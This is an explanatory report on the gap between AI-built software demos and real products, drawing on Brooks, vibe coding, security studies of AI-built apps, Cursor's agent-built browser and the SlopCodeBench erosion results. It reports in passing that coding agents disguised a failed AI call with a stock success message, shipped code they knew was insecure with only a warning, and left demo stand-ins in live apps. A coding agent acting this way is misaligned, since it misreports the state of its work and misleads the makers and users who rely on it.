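# From Prototype to Product: How AI-Generated Software Demonstrations Can Mislead Investors and Buyers

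## What separates a demonstration from a product

A software demonstration shows a program doing chosen tasks under conditions the presenter controls, while a product has to keep working for people its makers have never met. In a demonstration of an appointment-booking app for hair salons, someone picks a Tuesday slot on the founder's laptop, the calendar updates and a confirmation appears. Once 500 businesses use the app, two customers will eventually try to book the same slot at the same moment, a salon will change its opening hours after people have booked, and the payment company will have an outage on a Saturday morning. The app must also keep each salon's client list hidden from the others, and somebody has to restore the data after a failure and answer the owner whose bookings have vanished. On screen, the demonstration can look identical to a version that is ready for all of this.

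AI coding tools can now produce the laptop version from a written request within hours, but their effect on the version with 500 customers is harder to establish.

A prototype is an early working version that its makers build to learn something or to persuade someone, and that nobody should rely on yet. A product is software that people other than its makers can rely on, and that someone maintains, secures, operates and supports. A demonstration is a showing of either one, and the audience may have trouble telling which it is watching. The prototype-to-product gap is the work and evidence still missing when a prototype runs but is not yet a product. Hardening is the part of that work that makes the software secure, reliable and operable. The gap includes evidence because, even if a booking app could handle 500 salons, a buyer has little reason to believe so until someone has tried it under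 that load.

The size of the gap between a demonstration and a product depends on who will rely on the software. *An experiment in vibe coding* (Lawson, 2025) describes a travel itinerary app that an AI model wrote for the wife of Lawson, a software developer. It took about five hours of hands-on work and a $20 subscription, and it runs on a server that costs $1 a month. It has user accounts and a database that Lawson can back up. He still saw a lot of flaws in the approach, but the app's only user is happy with it and lives with the person who supports it, so for her it is close to being a product. Five hours of work would leave a great deal undone for salons that store customers' phone numbers and take card payments.

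Makers also differ in what they plan to do with a prototype afterwards. They build a throwaway prototype to answer a question, such as whether salon customers will book without phoning, then discard the code and write the product from scratch. An evolutionary prototype is the first stage of the product, and its makers extend the code until people can rely on it. Whether a shortcut is harmless depends on the plan. Keeping every booking in one plain file does no damage if the code will be discarded within a month. But if 500 salons will later share that code, someone will have to replace the file, and by then much of the other code may depend on it.

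Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, titled a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* "Plan to Throw One Away" (Brooks, 1975), which became the slogan for the throwaway plan. His later advice, which the chip-design company Cadence lists on its blog, recommends both building rapid prototypes to settle what the software should do and growing the software function by function as people run and test it.

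Either plan works only if somebody remembers which parts are missing. Cito and Bork (2025), in *Lost in Code Generation*, argue that AI has made this less likely. People have always been tempted to treat a prototype with a polished interface as finished, but the engineers who built it generally knew what shortcuts they had taken. Many people who now build with AI lack the training to know this and assume that software that runs is correct. Their prototypes can also go live, connect to a payment provider and acquire users within days, which removes the pause in which someone might have decided to make them more robust. Cito and Bork's example is Leonel Acevedo, who launched a subscription service without writing any of its code and attracted paying customers. The service slowed as users arrived. Then attackers bypassed the subscription check, used up his paid access to other companies' services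 and filled his database with junk. Cito and Bork present the case as an anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Brooks's factor of nine

Brooks made the best-known estimate of the gap half a century ago. He began with newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who outdo a large team, and asked why companies had not replaced their teams with such pairs. He answered that the two groups make different things. The pair in the garage writes a program, which is complete in itself and ready for its author to run on the machine where it was written. Brooks described two ways of making that program more useful, each of which takes additional work.

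One way to develop a program further is to turn it into what Brooks called a programming product, which anybody can run, test, repair and extend. Its programmers have to make it accept as wide a range of inputs as the method reasonably allows, test it with many cases that probe the edges of that range, and document it well enough for a stranger to fix it. By Brooks's estimate, this extra work at least triples the cost of the original, debugged program.

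The other way is to make the program a component of a programming system, a set of programs that work together on large tasks. A component has to match precisely defined interfaces, stay within fixed limits on memory and computer time, and pass tests alongside the other components in every expected combination. This also costs at least three times as much as the stand-alone program. Much of the added cost comes from testing, because the number of combinations multiplies with each new component. Suppose the booking app depends on four outside services, for payments, text messages, calendars and logins. If each can be working or failing, there are 16 situations to test, and adding a fifth service doubles that to 32.

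A program that goes both ways costs nine times as much. Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if each applies regardless of the other, and Brooks did call them "essentially independent" in a later edition, in a passage that Ballew (2021), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, reproduces. For a program that took 100 hours, the scheme gives these figures:

| What the programmers deliver | Multiple of the first cost | Hours |
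|---|---|---|
| A debugged program that its author can run | 1 | 100 |
| A product that anybody can run, test, repair and extend | at least 3 | at least 300 |
| A component that works inside a larger system | at least 3 | at least 300 |
| A product that is also part of a system | 9 | 900 |

When the program first runs properly, 800 of the 900 hours of work remain. Both of Brooks's factors are rules of thumb. He introduced the first with "as a rule of thumb, I estimate" and gave no data for either.

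Brooks's scheme probably understates the work that remains after a modern demonstration. It starts from a debugged program, whereas a demonstration has to work only for the steps the presenter has chosen. Brooks's list also covers less than an online service needs. It includes testing, documentation, integration and maintenance, which covers changes made for as long as customers use the software. It does not single out security against strangers on the internet, the daily operation of servers and backups, or support for customers who are stuck. The booking app needs most of these well before its tenth salon signs up, and all of them before its five-hundredth.

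### Vibe coding and reviewed code

The tools that have made a first version cheap to build use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early coding assistants completed a line or block of code that a programmer had started. A coding agent works through many steps towards a stated goal with little human input. It plans, writes code, runs it, and edits it based on the results. An AI app builder offers similar abilities to people who do not program. Earlier quick-build tools were aimed at the same people, but an app builder requires only instructions in ordinary language. Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) explained that users type or speak a few sentences into a platform such as Cursor or Bolt and get an app or a website back.

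In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for the most hands-off way of using these tools, in which you "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it. He pasted error messages back without comment, and when the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

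The term "vibe coding" soon spread to almost any programming with AI, which hides a difference that matters to anyone judging the result. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, uses the term only for software whose maker never looks at the code. He recommends the practice for disposable software with a small audience that understands the risks. Many professional programmers also have AI write all their code, but they review it and care about its internal structure. Fowler calls this agentic programming. Willison made a similar distinction in March 2025. He considered the result ordinary software development if a programmer had reviewed and tested the AI's code and could explain it to someone else. In a later talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy credited vibe coding with "raising the floor for everyone" and said the role of engineering with agents was to preserve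 professional standards.

Established projects normally require a second person to review every change, which enforces the difference between a demonstration and a product. The engineer ezyang (2025), in *Vibe coding case study*, called this requirement a bad match for vibe coding and one reason many strong engineers had never tried it. A start-up with a single founder has no second person to review the code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found the term used for everything from no review at all to structured testing with human checks. A founder who admits to vibe coding an app has therefore revealed little about its condition, including whether anyone has read the code.

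Even careful engineers are reading less code than they used to. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, reported that he no longer checks every line that agents write for his production software. He treats an agent much like another team in a large company, whose work he would use without inspecting it until something broke. The comparison makes him uneasy because an AI model, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

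### How much of the remaining work is cheaper

If AI cuts the first 100 hours of Brooks's example to five, about as long as Lawson took, and leaves the other 800 unchanged, the first version takes 95 percent less time. The whole product takes 805 hours instead of 900, or about 11 percent less. If AI speeds up all of the work equally, the product takes 45 hours. An investor or a buyer would mostly want to know whether the product will take closer to 45 hours or 805, but the demonstration is the same in both cases.

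Karpathy's own experience suggests that getting past the first version can be slow. In 2025 he built MenuGen, which turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, without writing any of the code himself. He quickly had a version running on his own computer. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, he recalled feeling 80 percent done at that stage, when he was closer to 20. The app then failed on a public server, and he lost an hour before he realised that the secret keys it needed were in a file still on his computer. To set up the login service, he had to buy a domain name and register the app with Google. The AI proposed matching payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who paid from a second address might never have received what they bought. Karpathy noticed and had it changed. He gave up on adding a database and a queue for long jobs, so a long menu could time out and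 refreshing the page wiped the results. People could sign up and pay for MenuGen, but he concluded that vibe coding a full web app was "not a good idea for anything of actual importance".

SaaStr's *How long it really takes to one shot an app*, from a site for people who run software companies, reports that one AI-built game took 40 to 55 hours over 16 days. It estimates that a single well-made request gets an app perhaps 40 percent of the way, and that software in production at scale needs another 30 to 60 minutes of upkeep a day indefinitely. That upkeep comes to about 180 to 365 hours a year, several times what the game took to build. Brooks's ratio implies that the first working version is 11 percent of the job, compared with 20 percent for Karpathy and 40 percent for SaaStr. The three figures cover different work, and the newer two are each one person's impression, so the increase is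 not evidence of a trend.

Both the tools and the models have improved since MenuGen. Some of Karpathy's trouble came from a model with outdated knowledge of other companies' services. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, writes that coding agents became markedly more capable in November 2025. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond first versions. Among the stronger studies that Siddeeq and colleagues could compare, 34 of 55 reported short-term productivity gains, while 15 of 19 reported that the software became harder to maintain over time. The reviewers rate both findings as weak evidence because some studies point the other way and many of the long-term reports assert the harm without measuring it.

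An outsider would have trouble telling how much of this work someone has done, even with access to the code. A long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to be a fair sign that a project's author had taken care. Willison can now produce a project with all three in half an hour, and he says he cannot tell by looking whether it is as good as one made carefully, even when the project is his own. He would rather know that somebody had used the software every day for two weeks.

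## How an AI coding tool produces a demonstration, and what it leaves out

People who ask an AI coding tool for an app usually describe what its users should be able to do. They are less likely to mention how to keep strangers out or what should happen when a payment fails. The tool either fills in these requirements or leaves them out, and the audience can't easily tell which from a demonstration.

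The whole process can take minutes. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, gave 100 written specifications to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and had each agent build every app twice from slightly different requests. The apps ranged from very simple ones, such as a page that asks for a visitor's name and greets them, to platforms with several kinds of user. The median app took 175 seconds, and 386 of the 400 started and ran without human repairs.

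### From a request to a public address

Cito and Bork use the example of a subscription service that sells access to another company's AI model. Suppose the service writes product descriptions for online shops at $20 a month, and the founder's whole request to the coding tool is one sentence saying this. The service needs all the parts described below, though agents may build them in a different order.

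The tool infers an interface from that sentence, with a home page, a price, a sign-up form and a box where a shop owner types a few facts about a product. A viewer can see and judge all of these. But the founder did not say what should appear when the AI model is unavailable, and the tool may choose something that hides the problem. In January 2026 DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, described a journal app with a button for AI summaries. The agent that built it had used a placeholder instead of asking for the real key to the AI service. The request for a summary failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence that began "Today was a good day". Anyone watching a demonstration could have mistaken that sentence for an AI summary.

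The service also needs a database, and the tool infers that it should store users, subscriptions and each customer's usage. The viewer sees that a saved description is still there after the page reloads. Nobody specified who may read which records, or how payments, subscriptions and usage relate. If the database does not link them, the founder cannot tell whether the customer who generated 10,000 descriptions last week has paid.

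The tool supplies a login form for an email address and a password, and the viewer sees the presenter sign in and reach a personal page. The request did not specify how to store passwords or what to do after 50 wrong guesses. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a public app whose sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. The code included a comment to add the check later. If the presenter typed the right password, the demonstration would have looked the same with or without the password check.

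An outside payment company provides the card form and reports whether the charge succeeded. The viewer sees the presenter pay and the paid features unlock. The founder never defined "paid", so the tool has to guess whether customers keep access after a refund or a failed renewal. It also has to decide which part of the program checks whether a customer has paid.

Finally, the tool or a hosting platform copies the program to a server and gives it a public address. Viewers can open the program on their own phones, so it looks as if it has launched. But nobody has said who should be able to open it, who will notice if it stops working, or how to recover the data if a bad update destroys it.

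In Cito and Bork's example, sign-up, payment and the AI model's first answer all work smoothly in the demonstration. Attackers later discover that they can get the same access without paying and charge their usage to the service's account.

### What a viewer cannot see

Whether the first of those attacks works depends on where the program checks for payment. Part of a web service runs in the visitor's browser, on a machine the visitor controls, and the rest runs on the maker's server. A client-side check runs in the browser and might keep the "Write description" button grey until the customer has paid. But the button only sends a message to the server, and anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can send the same message without it. With a server-side check, the server looks up the sender's subscription when the message arrives and calls the AI model only if it finds one. A presenter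 who has paid and clicks the button gets the same description with either check.

Cito and Bork turn the missing requirement into a rule that the server must confirm the subscription before every call to the AI model and record the usage under the signed-in customer's name. They propose tools that would extract such rules from finished code and convert them into automatic tests. An extracted rule would still be a guess until the maker confirmed it, because no one can tell from the code alone which features the maker meant to charge for.

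The second attack uses an exposed key. An API key is a long password that identifies the account the AI company bills. It belongs on the server, but the service also works if the key is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads, where anyone can copy it. Deng and colleagues found a project with written instructions to disguise its OpenAI key by shifting each character one or two places along, which the instructions described as making it safe to publish. The agent followed them, although anyone familiar with simple ciphers could recover the key.

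Isolation keeps one customer's data away from another's. A service's customers usually share a database, so whenever the program fetches saved descriptions, it has to select only those that belong to the signed-in customer. If the programmer or the agent omits that condition, the program fetches everyone's. When the presenter's account is the only one in the database, the program produces the same list with or without the condition.

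A rate limit caps how often one visitor can repeat an action. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists missing rate limits among the recurring weaknesses in AI-generated code for registering accounts and submitting payments. A presenter might request only three product descriptions during a demonstration, but if each one costs the founder one cent and somebody's script requests ten a second, the bill reaches $8,640 in a day.

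Backups and monitoring are useful only when something goes wrong. A backup is a separate copy of the data, and it is of little use unless someone has practised restoring it. Monitoring alerts the maker when errors increase or the service stops. Customers see neither on their screens, and a demonstration can run without them because it lasts a few minutes and the founder is already watching the service.

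### How common the omissions are

Deng and colleagues looked for omissions of this kind in apps that were already online. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that showed traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code. These included 984 web apps with a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random. AI auditors proposed possible weaknesses, and two of the researchers checked each surviving candidate against the code and the live site.

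The researchers found at least one weakness in 182 of the 200 apps, or 91 percent, and 1,186 in total. They rated about two thirds of these high or critical in severity. More than half came from what they call hidden security rules, requirements that safe software has to meet but that the request did not state, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 15 percent came from "demo-oriented design", in which the code contains a stand-in that is good enough to show. In one app, the code that was supposed to encrypt users' access tokens used a method that anyone can reverse. A comment beside the code described the method as insecure and meant for a quick demo, but it was running in the public version.

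The study did not compare the apps with similar ones written by people, so it does not establish how much of the problem is due to AI. It also covers only projects whose makers published their code. For half of the 9,041 apps, the first and last changes were no more than about eight days apart, and some of their makers may never have meant anyone to rely on them.

Makers can reduce omissions by asking for code that is ready for production. For 70 of the weaknesses, Deng and colleagues recreated the code as it was just before the weakness appeared, then had an agent repeat the task under different conditions. With a short request like one a non-expert might write, the weakness returned in 26 percent of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11 percent. With a detailed request that included technical instructions, the weakness returned in 46 percent of runs, apparently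 because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. Founders with some technical knowledge could therefore get a less secure app by writing a detailed request than by keeping it simple.

In about a fifth of the runs where the weakness returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A maker who accepts code without reading it could easily miss the warning.

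Andročec tested a longer instruction by ending half of the 400 requests with the same paragraph of security requirements, on matters such as password storage and access control. Automated scanners reported 35 percent fewer problems in those apps than in the others, and serious problems in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54. Much of the improvement was in settings that pass between server and browser without appearing on the page. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), a smaller study of six pairs of apps, had found 51 confirmed weaknesses without security instructions and 24 with them.

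As a side effect of the paragraph, the agents installed about twice as many packages of other people's code, and serious warnings about known flaws in such packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents also added packages that the apps did not need. Among 38 apps whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included packages for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of their counterparts built without the paragraph. Andročec counted scanner reports and did not confirm that an attacker could exploit the reported flaws, so the figures show the direction of the change more reliably than the number of exploitable flaws.

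### The 5,000 exposed apps

A widely repeated finding from 2026 is that more than 5,000 AI-built apps had no meaningful security. *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem*, a post on Adobe's developer blog, attributes the finding to unnamed security researchers and adds that about 40 percent of the apps exposed sensitive information. The numbers match those from a scan by Red Access, an Israeli cybersecurity company, but Red Access's own account is narrower.

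In a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, Red Access wrote that it had found more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets on the leading vibe-coding platforms. Roughly 5,000 "looked corporate", and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data without basic access controls. TechTarget, a trade publication, also reports 2,000 out of 5,000, but Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports about 5,000 assets with sensitive corporate data. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the company that did the scan. It is about half a percent of the 380,000 assets, but many of the rest may have been meant to be public.

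Axios opened several of the apps and confirmed they were exposed. One contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, and another had unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. The evidence for the total is weaker, because neither Red Access's article nor Axios explains how the company decided that an app looked corporate, and Red Access sells a product for finding such apps. Three platforms disputed its account. Base44 said Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable also said it had received no addresses, and Replit's chief executive pointed out that users can make an app private with one click.

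According to the researchers, some of the tools made apps public unless the maker changed a setting. An employee who builds a dashboard sees the same page whether or not strangers can open it.

### Makers who do not know what is missing

Red Access describes these makers as competent employees solving real problems, and nothing suggests that they meant to deceive anyone. A founder presenting a demonstration may not mean to either. Cito and Bork say that most engineers once remembered the shortcuts in their prototypes. If a buyer asked whether people could get the paid features for free, such an engineer could have warned that they could. A founder with no training might sincerely tell the buyer that this was impossible, because every time the founder had tried the service, payment had come before access.

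Cito and Bork add that an AI-built prototype has working functions as well as a polished interface, so it is harder to suspect that parts are missing. They extend the argument to professionals, who may inherit generated code from a colleague without knowing what the colleague asked the tool for. They do not apply it to large, regulated or safety-critical systems, where reviews and standards remain essential.

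Leonel Acevedo built his subscription service in days with tools such as Cursor, and its paying customers would have persuaded many people that it was finished. By his account, the attacks in 2025 started when he told the public how he had made it. He wrote on X, "guys, I'm under attack". A service with the same security holes might have run for months if its founder had attracted less attention.

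DAPLab's researchers found that users of these tools have trouble noticing faults because they describe what they see on the screen, while the agent works on code they do not read. The researchers built more than 15 apps with five tools, recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. The first two columns of the table below are theirs, and the third is an inference about what an audience would notice.

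| Pattern | DAPLab's example | In a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Layout differs from the request | A calendar lists its days in one column | Obvious |
| The app loses track of its current state | A task dragged down a list lands in the wrong place | Visible if someone drags a task |
| Wrong business rules | A discount on large orders applies only to expensive items | Visible only with certain orders |
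| Data errors | The app uses the wrong identification number to update a record | Visible if someone looks for the update |
| Failed links to outside services | A stock sentence replaces an AI summary | Looks like success |
| Security weaknesses | Ordinary users get answers from private administrators' code | Invisible from an administrator's account |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same connection settings | Invisible |
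| Poor awareness of the existing code | The agent writes a standard calculation from scratch | Invisible |
| Poor error handling | A failed summary leaves "Generating…" on the screen | Visible only if the summary fails |

The discount example shows how a fault can go unnoticed in a demonstration. The shop was supposed to take 10 percent off any order over $40, but the agent's code took it off each item that cost more than $40. For a single $50 item, both methods give a discount of $5. For two $30 items, the customer should get $6 off but gets nothing. A presenter who happens to choose the $50 item will see the correct price.

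DAPLab does not report how often each pattern occurred, and its collection of failures does not measure how often the tools succeeded. Its tests date from November 2025, when, according to Fowler, coding agents became markedly more capable, so some of the nine patterns may be rarer now.

### What the engineers had to decide

Engineers who know what to ask for can get much further with the same kind of tool. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team that had run similar software before used AI to build two systems it could deploy. In one, project teams upload documents and teach a shared AI assistant. The other answers questions from students and researchers about collections of documents and cites its sources. Before writing any code, the team listed its requirements, including isolation, access control and background processing.

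The AI wrote much of the routine code, such as interface components and the parts of the server that receive requests, and this code often worked after small changes. But the early code for the first system fetched data without filtering it by project, so one project's members could have accessed another's data. The engineers added the missing filter. The generated code also processed large uploads while the user waited, and the engineers moved that work into the background.

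Other decisions depended on each system's purpose. The team had to decide when the assistant should permanently remember something said in a conversation. For the research system, the AI had produced citations without checking that they matched the documents the answer was based on, so the engineers designed a check.

To test isolation, they set up several organisations and tried to get from one project into another, through the interface and by sending requests straight to the server. They also tried administrator actions from ordinary accounts to confirm that the system refused them. A seller has no reason to include either test in a sales demonstration.

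Shuvo and colleagues retrospectively evaluated systems they had built themselves, using their records. They did not measure how much time the AI saved or how many defects remained. Their account is still useful evidence that generated code can be the start of a deployable system when experienced people specify and check the important parts. They say the work shifted from writing routine code to defining constraints and verifying that the code obeyed them.

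### Cursor's browser

The response to a much larger project showed that specialists can also struggle to judge a demonstration. In January 2026 Cursor, the maker of the coding tool, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and written over a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post had drawn more than six million views. Cursor had also published the code, so outsiders could try it.

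One of them was a developer who writes under the name embedding-shapes. Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code would not compile, meaning that a computer could not turn it into a program and run it. The developer checked the last 100 recorded changes and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's announcement included a video of the browser but no instructions for building it and no version known to work. The developer conceded that Cursor had never said the browser worked, but the video and phrases such as "meaningful progress" had created that impression.

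Cursor soon added instructions. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page was legible, though a huge plus sign floated near the search button, and his own site looked mostly correct. He was impressed but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon.

A few days later, Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, gave more details in an interview that Willison (2026) summarised in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Pages from Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not run because an agent had switched it off while the code that handles it was unfinished. Lin said Cursor built the browser to study how large numbers of agents work together and never intended it to be production software. About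 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

Lin had also let the agents leave small errors in the shared code, because requiring every change to compile would have slowed them all down. The agents were making thousands of changes an hour. If the 100 changes that embedding-shapes examined came at that pace, they covered only a few minutes of work, and Lin's policy could explain why none compiled cleanly. Readers of the announcement could not have known this.

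The browser was also not built entirely "from scratch". The agents had used existing libraries, including one that handles part of page layout, and Lin said they perhaps should have written some of those parts themselves. Software Improvement Group, a company that assesses software quality, quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found in the agents' planning documents that they had used existing browsers as guides. Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told Goldman that he would not replace Chrome with the new browser, but that it was better than anything earlier models could have produced.

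The developer embedding-shapes was annoyed enough by the hype around Cursor's browser to try building one too. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the developer and a single agent built a browser that displays web pages in three days. It took 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's had grown to about 1.6 million. The two may differ in which pages they can handle, but the number of lines in Cursor's announcement was a poor guide to how much of a browser Cursor had built.

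## What happens when generated software has to be changed

Suppose two versions of the salon booking app both assume that every appointment lasts 30 minutes. In the first, the number 30 appears in one place and the rest of the code refers to it. In the second, the coding agent wrote 30 separately into the calendar, the reminder, the check for double bookings and eight other places. Both versions book a Tuesday slot correctly. If the salons then switch to 45-minute appointments, the first version needs one edit and the second needs eleven. If the programmer misses the edit to the double-booking check, the app will accept appointments that overlap.

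Maintainability is how easily and safely people can correct and extend software. Testing a finished program can't measure it, because a test only compares the program's output with the expected output, and the two booking apps produce the same output. They differ in how their code is arranged, which matters only when someone needs to change it. A change can also cause a regression, which means it breaks a feature that used to work. To find out how often this happens, someone has to keep changing the software and retest all of it each time.

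Most coding benchmarks don't test how well agents can change software they generated earlier. They give an agent one task, grade the result and discard it. Some set a series of changes, but to software that people designed, so the agents never have to deal with the consequences of their own early shortcuts.

### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *SlopCodeBench* to fill this gap. They published it in March and have since revised it. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, an agent receives new requirements and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation.

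In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to find words and simple text patterns in files written in Python. The second checkpoint adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches that recognise the code's structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python's peculiarities will have a lot to rewrite by the second checkpoint. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

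The agents never see the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for the new features and every test from the earlier checkpoints. None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues evaluated solved a whole problem this way. GPT 5.5 did best, strictly solving 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent).

The strict score is harsh because one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint fails every later one. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT 5.5's score rises to 28.1 percent. Opus 4.6 did best on the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the requirements state or show explicitly, with 67.3 percent. A presenter who kept to the core features would therefore have had working features to show at about two thirds of the checkpoints, even though the complete program was correct at fewer than one in ten.

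As the programs grew, the share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end, averaged over the models, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this decline may be due to harder requirements at later checkpoints rather than bad code. Orlanski and colleagues did not give agents a well-designed program at the same late checkpoint for comparison. They cite a benchmark called EvoClaw, which chained agents' work across 98 milestones and in which pass rates also fell, from 80 percent to 38 percent.

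### How to measure erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two properties of the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. A function is a named block of code that is supposed to do one job, and structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that has accumulated in its most complicated functions.

The complexity of a function is roughly the number of independent routes through it. A function that makes no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" adds one more. Orlanski and colleagues combine complexity with length to get what they call mass:

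mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Because of the square root, a function that becomes four times as long only doubles its mass, so complexity counts for more than length.

Suppose the booking app has one 100-line function that handles bookings, with a complexity of 20, and nine 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The founder asks for a waiting list. The agent can add the feature to the booking function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, or write two new 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5.

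| | Mass of the large function | Mass of the small functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 × √100 = 200 | 9 × 4 × √25 = 180 | 200 ÷ 380 = 53% |
| Waiting list patched into the large function | 30 × √144 = 360 | 180 | 360 ÷ 540 = 67% |
| Waiting list in two new functions | 200 | 180 + 2 × 5 × √25 = 230 | 200 ÷ 430 = 47% |

The customers get the same waiting list either way.

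In the experiments, the agents mostly patched existing code. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. Part of the growth came from seven options that users could type, in either of two styles, when starting the program. The agent wrote separate code for each style of each option instead of one piece of code that handled any option.

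It is less clear how much damage erosion does. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion predicted what happened at the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (-0.018) and a weak one with cost (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at -0.212 and 0.502. Changing the complexity cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. These figures cover only the agents' own success and cost. A person who had to find a fault in that 240-line function might have more trouble than an agent, but the experiment did not test this.

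### Comparison with code written by people

Code written by people also erodes. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 recorded changes from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
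| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

A project's popularity made little difference to erosion. Average erosion was 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars (which work like bookmarks) and 0.37 in those with over 10,000.

The agents' code is clearly worse on these measures, but the fivefold difference in the last row compares different kinds of steps. A checkpoint always adds features, while a human step is the gap between two sampled changes and might contain a corrected typo or a year of work. The human projects are also ones that somebody has cared enough to maintain, whereas the agents were told to write a correct program and then, "That is all you need to do."

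High verbosity can also be deliberate. Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep a separate file for each family of models even where the files overlap.

Some of the human projects may contain AI-written code. In 321 projects with enough history before and after January 2024, erosion rose by a median of 0.014 after that date, about half of what an agent added at a single checkpoint.

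### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two longer instructions on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, including deep nesting and "god functions" that do everything. The other told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards.

The list of bad habits cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, its strict score fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. With the same instruction, GPT 5.3 Codex's strict score stayed at 11.2 percent, and GPT 5.4's fell by 1.5 points. The two instructions raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12 percent on average.

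The programs started out cleaner but in most cases deteriorated at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4 when given the list of bad habits, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints. A founder can evidently get tidier code by asking for it, but the tidier programs from these models were somewhat less likely to be correct.

The results for newer models are only partly different. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, keeps a page called *SlopCode Bench* that lists results for models released up to the autumn of 2026. The table below shows the percentage of checkpoints that a selection of these models solved under each rule.

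| Model and effort setting | Strict | Without earlier tests | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
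| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

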